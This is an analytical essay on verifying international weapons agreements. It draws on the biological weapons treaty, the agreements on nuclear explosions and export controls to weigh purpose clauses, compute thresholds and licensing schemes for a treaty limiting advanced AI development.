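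They focus on two properties of a technology. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on physical features, on how states develop and deploy each version, and on how quickly someone can convert one into the other. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when uses are hard to tell apart, and close inspection reveals more of a country's other secrets when the technology is widely used there.

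Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with, from early firearms to cyber weapons. They split the histories of some technologies into periods, giving 29 episodes in total, and rated each episode high or low on both properties. They then used treaties and histories of negotiations, including declassified records, to see whether states had reached agreements and how they had checked compliance. The table gives one example of each combination of ratings.

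| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Long-range rockets after 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: an agreement with intrusive inspections |
| Many uses | Ships: agreements that states checked through their own intelligence | Space technology after 1970: talks, but no agreement |

Rockets are the most instructive case because their purpose became observable over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites, so the Americans could tell them apart from a distance. They stopped demanding inspections,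 and the two countries agreed on limits.

Talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed three times between 1978 and 1989. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also dock to sabotage it. The Soviets wanted the American Space Shuttle banned as an anti-satellite weapon, and the CIA thought that the civilian space station Mir would give the Soviet military cover for weapons research. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections could disclose too much about American satellites.

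Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, but governments accepted inspectors because a visitor to a reactor learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. West German officials complained in 1967 that Soviet inspectors might steal nuclear know-how, but they did not mention wider military secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe score 23 of the 29 episodes as strongly supporting their theory. But they rated the technologies as well as the outcomes, and a two-level scale leaves room for judgement. The two treaties that matter most for the general purpose criterion also fit the theory awkwardly. Vaynman and Volpe give modern biological and chemical technology the same ratings, since both have few military uses and many civilian ones, and the two kinds of use are hard to tell apart. Yet they place biology in the "dead zone", where they expect agreements to fail,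 and chemistry in a category where inspections can work. The ratings therefore do not explain why the chemical treaty has inspectors and the biological one has none.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone too. They think military AI systems will probably look like civilian ones, with any sign of their use hidden in the code. Inspectors would need access to the systems' inner workings, and governments would refuse because the same methods are likely to be in use across their armed forces and industries. The forecast is reasonable, but AI was not among the 24 technologies. Vaynman and Volpe left out inventions such as electricity that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI as an enabling technology of much the same kind. Their forecast also concerns military uses. A ban on ASI in anyone's hands would not require inspectors to distinguish military models from civilian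 ones.

They suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of capabilities, because others can observe the effects of an action. They admit that a government could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for hacking, since victims often notice a break-in and can recover. Waiting for damage would be a poor way to control an engineered epidemic, or an ASI that nobody could switch off.

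### Why the biological treaty has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention has had this problem for half a century because it has no system for checking what anyone's germs are for. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026) reports that officials once considered restricting breweries because the same equipment can produce germs for weapons.

The parties began negotiating a protocol in 1995 to make compliance easier to check. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Toth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. It would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories, accept routine visits to some of them, and allow investigations of suspected violations. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, told the negotiators that the United States could not support the text, even with changes. The State Department's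 International Information Programs reprinted his statement in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"* (2001).

Mahley argued that the chemical treaty was the wrong model for biology. The ingredients of chemical weapons are toxic and corrosive, so companies make them in a limited number of plants with recognisable equipment. If inspectors find such a plant undeclared, that is suspicious in itself. In biology, almost any laboratory of some size could work on weapons. The United States alone had thousands of relevant sites, perhaps tens of thousands, and the list kept changing. Governments would declare what he called an almost random set of them, and inspectors would visit a random sample of that set. Most visits would also be in the countries least likely to cheat.

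He added that American officials had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce reliable information. In Bayesian terms, he thought the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

His other objections concerned secrets. Visits could reveal the layout of a production line or weaknesses in America's defences against germ attacks. A factory that hid such details might look guilty, and a rival could exploit the suspicion. Visits can reveal both too much and too little, because a visitor can learn how much vaccine a factory is able to make, which would be useful to a competitor, without learning what the factory will grow next month.

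The protocol's supporters replied almost at once. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol*, called the American reasoning illogical and noted that more than 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had just backed the chairman's text. By their count, the United States had submitted about 16 of more than 450 working papers, and these gave little sign that it had constantly objected to the whole approach. This is evidence about American diplomacy more than about whether visits would work.

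Their stronger argument was that the protocol would be one part of a "web of deterrence", along with controls on dangerous germs, protective measures such as vaccines, and a firm response to any attack. The protocol did not have to catch violators on its own, because a government facing all of these should conclude that the weapons were not worth having.

Mahley and his critics were partly answering different questions. He asked whether visits would find a secret programme, while they asked whether the added risk of discovery would discourage a government from starting one. Even a 5 per cent chance of discovery can be enough to make cheating not worthwhile, if the penalty is more than 20 times the gain. But the penalty has to be credible, and a permanent member of the Security Council can veto action against itself, so the protocol would probably have deterred small countries more than large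 ones. Mahley's point about numbers is harder to answer, because governments would not declare a secret laboratory and routine visits would therefore never reach it.

The talks collapsed that summer (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*). In December the United States proposed ending the negotiating process altogether, and the treaty's review conference broke up on its last day without a final declaration (Brugger, *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*).

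### The 2025 proposal for AI verification

The American position appeared to change on 23 September 2025, when President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Russia called the idea "brilliant", according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025). Fluegel reports that no expert expects AI to close the gap alone and that some increasingly doubt whether true verification is possible at all, but he urges diplomats to use the political opening before it closes.

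It seems to have produced very little so far. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* reports that the White House and the State Department published no plan. American officials briefed several governments shortly before the convention's meetings in Geneva that December and held a lunchtime event during the meetings. The senior official at the event, Thomas DiNanno, suggested that AI could help governments fill in their annual reports, flag worrying research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification again at the end of his speech but did not connect it to AI.

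Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* points out that AI cannot create a verification system the parties have not agreed to. AI could still help them compare and interpret the information they share. Bayes' rule suggests it would help most by combining many weak clues. Ten independent clues, each only 1.84 times more likely under a prohibited purpose, would together reach the ratio of 441. A program that read every purchase order, scientific paper and job advertisement might find clues that no human team would have time to look for. But clues from the same laboratory are seldom independent, because one good cover story can explain all ten. Collecting more clues also does not help identify a prohibited purpose if they are equally common at lawful laboratories.

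In 2022 the parties set up a working group to strengthen the convention, due to finish in December 2025. It failed to agree on a report, so governments gave it three more weeks of meetings in 2026. The 2025 draft included the idea of another working group, on compliance and verification, which could propose legally binding measures. After the August session, NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported progress on a system for reviewing new science but continuing disputes over controls on transfers. Five days of negotiation then remained before the group had to report to the 2027 review conference. In December 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told the group that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance (The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026)).

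### What an unverifiable ban can still do

Nearly every government has nevertheless kept the convention, and there are good reasons to have a ban that inspectors cannot check. On the day he rejected the protocol, Mahley told reporters that even without it, every party still had a duty to have no biological weapons and to punish anyone who worked on them (International Information Programs (2001)).

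A ban changes what officials can propose openly. A general can ask for a germ weapons laboratory and recruit scientists with an honest job description if no law forbids it. Under a ban, he has to ask his colleagues to break the law and keep it secret. Some will refuse, and he will have to exclude others who might talk.

People who do talk can provide the evidence that inspectors lack. A memo ordering staff to make a germ suitable for missiles might be thousands of times more likely to exist in a prohibited programme than in a lawful one, so a single genuine copy could raise the odds that a programme is prohibited well past 9 to 1. With a clear rule, an engineer knows that such a memo is worth reporting. Without one, she may have only a vague suspicion, and a confidentiality agreement that restricts what she can say. Prosecutors can also establish intent much more easily than inspectors on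 a guided tour of a foreign laboratory, because police with a warrant can search a suspect's messages. Cheng Le, who tried to buy ricin in 2014, wrote to his supplier about the buyers he had lined up.

The ban also settles the legal status of a programme once it is discovered. After defectors revealed the Soviet germ weapons programme, Britain and the United States could demand its closure as a legal duty, and President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to it in 1992. American officials have continued to doubt that Russia fully complied. The case also shows the limits of this defence, since the Soviet Union had run the programme for well over a decade while party to the treaty.

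### When rivals would still race

The ban on biological weapons has an advantage that an AI ban may lack. As Lewis points out, germ weapons are unpredictable and hard to deliver, and can infect the attacker's own side. Most governments give up little by renouncing them, so they can tolerate some doubt about whether their rivals comply.

A rough formula shows why this matters. A government that cares only about its own advantage would comply if

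> p × F > (1 − q) × G + q × L

Here p is the chance that others detect cheating, F is the penalty, and q is the chance that the rival is secretly cheating. G is the gain from cheating on a rival that complies, and L is the loss that the government avoids by cheating when its rival does.

Suppose, in invented units, that p is 10 per cent and F is 50, so the expected penalty is 5. For an unreliable weapon, G and L might both be 3, and the government complies however much it distrusts its rival. For an AI system that the government expects to give it decisive power, G might be 20 and L might be 60. If it sees a 20 per cent chance that the rival is cheating, the right-hand side is 28, which exceeds the expected penalty, so it cheats.

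Fear alone can produce the same result. If the government does not want to dominate anyone, G is zero, but the right-hand side is still 12. It would comply only if it thought the chance of a secret rival programme was below about 8 per cent. Inspections that cannot reveal purpose would do little to reassure it, so two governments that both prefer a ban could still end up racing.

The calculation changes if leaders believe that nobody could control ASI. They would then have nothing to gain from building it, and little to gain from joining a race that the other side had started, because both would lose. A ban would almost enforce itself. Lewis argues that the Cuban missile crisis gave American and Soviet leaders this kind of shared fear, and that no such shared fear exists about AI. He thinks China is worried about AI as a weapon but seems to believe it can manage the risk without pausing development.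 Beliefs are also as hard to observe as purposes, so a leader who expects disaster cannot be sure that a rival leader does not trust his own engineers to control ASI.

An unverifiable purpose clause should therefore work best against using AI to design germ weapons, which few governments want and which the police can often investigate. It would work less well against hacking, because many governments value their ability to break into foreign networks, though they might still support the rule as a way to prosecute criminals. For ASI, the clause would be enough only if leaders shared the fear of losing control, or if news of secret work reliably got out while others still had time to respond. News of a project with thousands of staff would probably leak. But as AI systems take over more of the research, a secret project will need fewer people, so fewer will be able to report it.

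## Rules that lean less on purpose

A nuclear charge for digging a canal works in the same way as a warhead, so governments eventually stopped trying to separate the two by purpose. In Project Plowshare, American scientists used nuclear charges to blast craters and release natural gas from rock. The Soviet Union set off more than 120 nuclear charges for peaceful purposes. In 1966, one of them put out a gas well fire in Uzbekistan that had burned for almost three years. But a country that could build such a charge could also build a bomb, so the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars countries without nuclear weapons from making nuclear explosives of any kind.

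Gilinsky recalls in *More on nuclear treaties* (2024) that countries without nuclear weapons were afraid of missing an important technology. In return for joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they insisted on a promise, set out in Article V, that the nuclear powers would share the benefits of peaceful explosions with them. India, which had not joined the treaty, exploded a device in 1974 and announced that its purpose was peaceful, as a United Nations paper records. Other countries could measure the blast with seismometers but could not determine its purpose from those measurements.

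### The treaty that sorted explosions by place

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. They also needed a rule for peaceful explosions, because otherwise either country could have tested a larger weapon and claimed the explosion was for engineering. According to the official commentary in the U.S. Department of State's *PNE Treaty*, the two kinds of explosion use essentially the same technology.

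The negotiators decided in 1976 to classify underground nuclear explosions by location. Those outside the declared weapons test sites counted as peaceful and fell under the new treaty, while those at the test sites fell under the 1974 treaty. Both treaties limited a single explosion to 150 kilotons, so a government gained very little by lying about its purpose.

Canal builders would have wanted to fire several charges together, and distant seismometers can't reliably separate blasts that are close in place and time. The treaty allowed a group of blasts to total up to 1,500 kilotons. If a group's total exceeded 150 kilotons, observers from the other country could come to the site and measure each blast, as the U.S. Department of State explained at the time. The Soviet Union had never before accepted on-site observation under an arms control agreement, according to the Ford Presidential Library's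 *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*.

Purpose still mattered in one agreed statement, which said that testing a nuclear explosive to develop it was not a peaceful application. Such tests therefore had to take place at a weapons test site. The treaty did not enter into force until December 1990, long after the American programme had ended.

### A ban on every explosion

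The Acronym Institute reported that China reopened the question of peaceful nuclear explosions during the negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, proposing that they stay lawful. According to the United Nations record, Austria's delegate objected that doubts about whether an explosion was peaceful or military "would be inevitable". Canada rejected the whole concept. The final treaty, completed in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions, whatever their stated purpose.

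China got a review clause that lets the treaty's members consider allowing peaceful explosions ten years after the treaty enters into force. They can allow them only if they all agree and then amend the treaty to rule out any military benefit. The American government wrote in its article-by-article analysis that it knows of no way to rule out that benefit and does not foresee one, so peaceful explosions will probably stay banned.

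The nuclear powers also discussed permitting very small explosions. The United States suggested a limit equal to 1.8 kilograms of TNT, while France reportedly favoured 100 to 300 tonnes. Other delegations disliked even the American figure, because they thought American scientists were skilled enough to learn a lot about weapon design from explosions that small. The negotiators eventually agreed not to set a threshold. A threshold generally restrains a less skilled developer more than an expert one, and this would be true for AI as well.

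Countries lost little by banning nuclear explosions regardless of purpose. Engineers had other ways to dig canals and store gas, and the gas that Plowshare released was radioactive. A government that wanted to deflect an asteroid with a nuclear charge would have to get the treaty changed first, but that is a remote problem. Ignoring purpose also makes disputes simpler, though not always easy to settle. The United States has accused China of a secret test, which China denies. Both accept that a test would be wrong and disagree only about whether one happened. According to VCDNP (2026), a research centre in Vienna, the monitoring network can confidently identify the cause of a blast only if it is equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Inspectors can't visit the site because the treaty is not yet in force.

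A ban on all AI training would be just as simple, but it would stop far more useful work. Hospitals, drug companies and banks train models every day, and no other method would do the same work. An AI agreement therefore needs some way to let most of this training continue.

### Four ways to share the load

One way is to combine a measurable limit with a purpose clause. Work above the limit is prohibited whatever its aim, so inspectors only have to count chips and computing time. Work below it is lawful unless other evidence, such as a defector's documents, shows a prohibited purpose, in which case a court or the agreement's council decides. The limit covers a company that keeps enlarging its assistant, and the purpose clause covers a terrorist who modifies a free model. Neither would cover a small project whose aims nobody can prove.

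Under a default ban with licensed purposes, the developer names a purpose, and officials approve or refuse it before work starts. Inspectors then compare the work with the licence. If a company with a licence to read X-rays trains its model on malware, inspectors don't have to work out why, because the licence did not cover it. The weak point is that officials may be slow, biased or badly informed. The test ban's review clause requires every member to agree, so a single government can refuse permission for ever.

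Under a recklessness standard, as in ControlAI's draft, a court looks at what the developer knew about the danger and what precautions it took. The evidence would be test results, staff warnings and meeting minutes. But the standard gives developers a reason not to run tests that would reveal the danger, unless the law separately requires them. Courts also normally decide after the event, which is too late for ASI.

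Export controls are a fourth way, in which the law regulates the seller. American rules list many goods that need an export licence, but they also require one for unlisted goods if the seller knows the buyer will use them for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Exporters call these catch-all controls. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability, and officials can infer it when a seller deliberately avoids finding out. The Commerce Department publishes a list of warning signs, such as a small bakery ordering sophisticated computers. A salesperson who checks an order against that list is in effect applying the types-and-quantities test. In the European Union, an exporter who is aware of such a use must tell the national authority, which decides whether the sale needs a licence.

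In May 2025 the Commerce Department extended this reasoning to AI. It warned chip sellers and cloud companies that they might need a licence if they knew a customer would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of a Chinese company.

The seller sees the order, the customer and the delivery address, but not the model. This is enough to stop a careless buyer, but a careful one can set up a company with a plausible website or buy from a dealer in a third country who asks no questions. The seller also loses money by refusing suspicious orders. Catch-all controls suit chips, which few companies make and which have to physically cross a border. They are much less effective for published model weights, because there is no sale to refuse. They would be weakest against ASI, because a laboratory that orders 100,000 chips to build a better assistant raises no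 warning sign.

### The MIRI draft as a combination

The MIRI draft uses nearly all of these methods. At its core, it requires approval for training from 10²² FLOP and bans training above 10²⁴. It also limits further training of models that existed before the agreement to 10²³ FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimated that 50 to 100 models already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these models. Governments could not take those weights back, but could still stop anyone from changing them very much. For gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the limit is 2 per cent of the original computation. That is ample for teaching the model a hospital's terminology, but it may also allow larger changes, because later training can improve a model's reasoning far more than its share of the computation suggests.

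Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do. They chose to limit FLOP instead because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it, but an engineer can estimate the computation from the training plan. They also wanted to avoid arguments about the meaning of words, and cite the 150-kiloton limit as a precedent. Chips can do arithmetic with shorter or longer numbers, which creates a loophole in the counting. To close it, the draft counts both the equivalent in 16-bit operations and the total in whatever format the developer used, and takes the higher figure.

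Inspectors could also limit training physically, without asking a data centre's owner what the chips are for. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. If inspectors fitted slow cables, the data centre could still serve customers but could barely train models.

Measurement also affects whether rivals would comply. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China. In an invented example with a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected penalty was too small to stop a government from cheating if it thought AI would give it decisive power. With the same penalty, the chance of detection would have to exceed 56 per cent to deter that government, or 24 per cent to deter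 one that only feared its rival.

A FLOP limit could bring detection closer to those figures, but less reliably than it first appears. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100 chips are hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. At the speed they assume, 100 hidden chips would pass 10²⁴ FLOP in just under four months. The low limit gives a wide safety margin, but someone can break it with equipment that fits in an ordinary office.

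### Where measurement runs out

A model's capability depends on the method used to build it as well as on computing power, and someone can work out a better method on a whiteboard. The draft addresses this in two ways.

The list of approved techniques is the more practical rule. If inspectors find an unlisted technique in the training code, they can refuse the run, and the technique is also a sign that someone has been doing restricted research. As with the FLOP limit, purpose is irrelevant, so a university that invented a better way to train weather models would have to get it approved before using it in a monitored run.

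The research controls are harder to apply. Officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They also point to a centre set up in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. This example suggests that paying researchers may work better than threatening them.

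The draft judges research by its effect, but the effect of unfinished research can't yet be measured and is a matter of opinion. The researcher's aim is some of the best evidence about it, so an interviewer who asks about a new algorithm will soon ask what it is for. In a 2025 talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that telling benign AI work from dangerous work is one of the main difficulties in checking compliance.

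The draft has a similar gap for finished models. Scher and colleagues admit that it is much easier to check whether someone is training a new model than whether an existing one is being used for dangerous work. They were not very worried, because in August 2025 existing models did not seem able to contribute much to creating ASI. METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research suggests that this is no longer true. A laboratory could now run permitted models on permitted chips, with slow cables, and use them to look for better training methods all day.

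### How fast the limit wears out

Better methods also make the FLOP limit itself less effective over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in August 2026 would match one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a year earlier. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about that much to train its V3 model, which Scher and colleagues had described as near the state of the art. On their figures, the limit therefore stopped keeping new models less capable than V3 within a year.

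The estimate comes from research published in 2024, and progress may have sped up since then. METR estimated in 2026 that the pace had doubled, but for ability at tasks rather than efficiency in training. The two rates are not directly comparable, though the effect of a faster rate is still worth checking. The table shows how much computation the old methods would have needed to match a model trained exactly at the limit.

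| Years after setting the limit | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold gain a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |

The lower limit also becomes less effective over time. After a little over four years at the threefold rate, a run of 10²² FLOP, which needs no approval, could produce what once took 10²⁴. At the sixfold rate, this would take about two and a half years. Anyone with 16 chips could then train a model in a week that the draft was meant to ban. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven by itself.

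One remedy is to keep lowering the limits. Miotti's treaty would have its members review them at least once a year. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can lower them immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China must both agree. But lowering the limits would be hardest on honest developers. If the limit falls because people elsewhere have found better methods, a hospital that may use only listed techniques has less computing power and can't use the better methods to make up for it. Officials would have to add those methods to the list, which would spread them, or let the hospital's models get worse.

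Scher and colleagues see the research controls as the real remedy, because the limits would last if the methods stopped improving. In the long run, the draft's measurable limits therefore depend on the research controls, which are the hardest part of the draft to measure.

### The four cases under four designs

The table applies four designs to the toxicity model, the vulnerability finder, the commercial assistant and the programme to automate AI research. "Purpose only" is the specimen clause. "Threshold only" bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP. "Purpose plus threshold" makes breaking either rule a violation. "Licence by purpose" requires a licence, granted for a named purpose, before anyone trains a model above 10²² FLOP, builds a model of any size to predict toxicity or find software flaws, or automates AI research.

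| Case | Purpose only | Threshold only | Purpose plus threshold | Licence by purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity model | Catches known weapons work. Misses a secret switch to designing poisons. Costs lawful users little. | Misses all weapons work, because the model is too small. Costs nothing. | Same as purpose only. | Catches any unlicensed search for poisons. Misses a lie that inspectors don't detect. Costs small research teams time and fees. |
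| Vulnerability finder | Catches attacks without consent. Misses a gang that poses as a testing firm. Costs lawful users little. | Misses all attacks. Costs nothing. | Same as purpose only. | Catches unlicensed builders. Misses a criminal employee of a licensed firm. Costs independent testers the right to build their own tools. |
| Commercial assistant | Catches a developer that says it wants ASI. Misses one that hides the aim or reaches ASI by accident. Costs lawful users little. | Catches every new assistant of this size. Misses an equally capable one that needs less computation. Costs the public the new assistant. | Catches both the large assistant and a smaller one meant to lead to ASI. Misses a small one with a hidden aim. Costs the public the new assistant. | Catches unlicensed training. Misses a licensed model that turns out far more capable than expected. Costs the public whatever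 officials refuse. |
| Automated AI research | Catches an open attempt at ASI. Misses a programme meant to save money. Costs lawful users little. | Catches large training runs. Misses research that existing models do. Costs harmless large experiments. | Catches open attempts and large runs. Misses a money-saving programme with small runs. Costs harmless large experiments. | Catches any unlicensed programme. Misses one on hidden computers. Costs universities and volunteers much of their freedom to experiment. |

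Adding a threshold doesn't affect the two specialised models, which are too small to reach it. It makes a large difference for the assistant, where purpose is nearly useless as a test, but it means giving up the assistant. A drafter who thinks the risk from ASI is small would probably find that loss too great. One who agrees with Scher and colleagues would accept it, and would then worry more about an assistant that stays below the threshold.

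Only the licence reliably covers a research programme that has no bad purpose and no large training run, but it would also cover the open-source maintainer who adds a feature for unsupervised experiments. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that laws on the most advanced AI should cover large developers, not particular models or uses. Their proposal is for domestic regulation, but an agreement could adapt it by requiring a research licence only from organisations above a certain size, which could exempt the maintainer. Officials could establish an organisation's size from its accounts, payroll and chip purchases, without asking about anyone's aims.

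This would work as long as dangerous research needs a large organisation. If AI systems take over most of the work, a team of ten with rented chips might do what now takes a thousand people, and its payroll would look like any other start-up's. Officials would then have to lower the size limit too, and eventually it would apply to the maintainer again.
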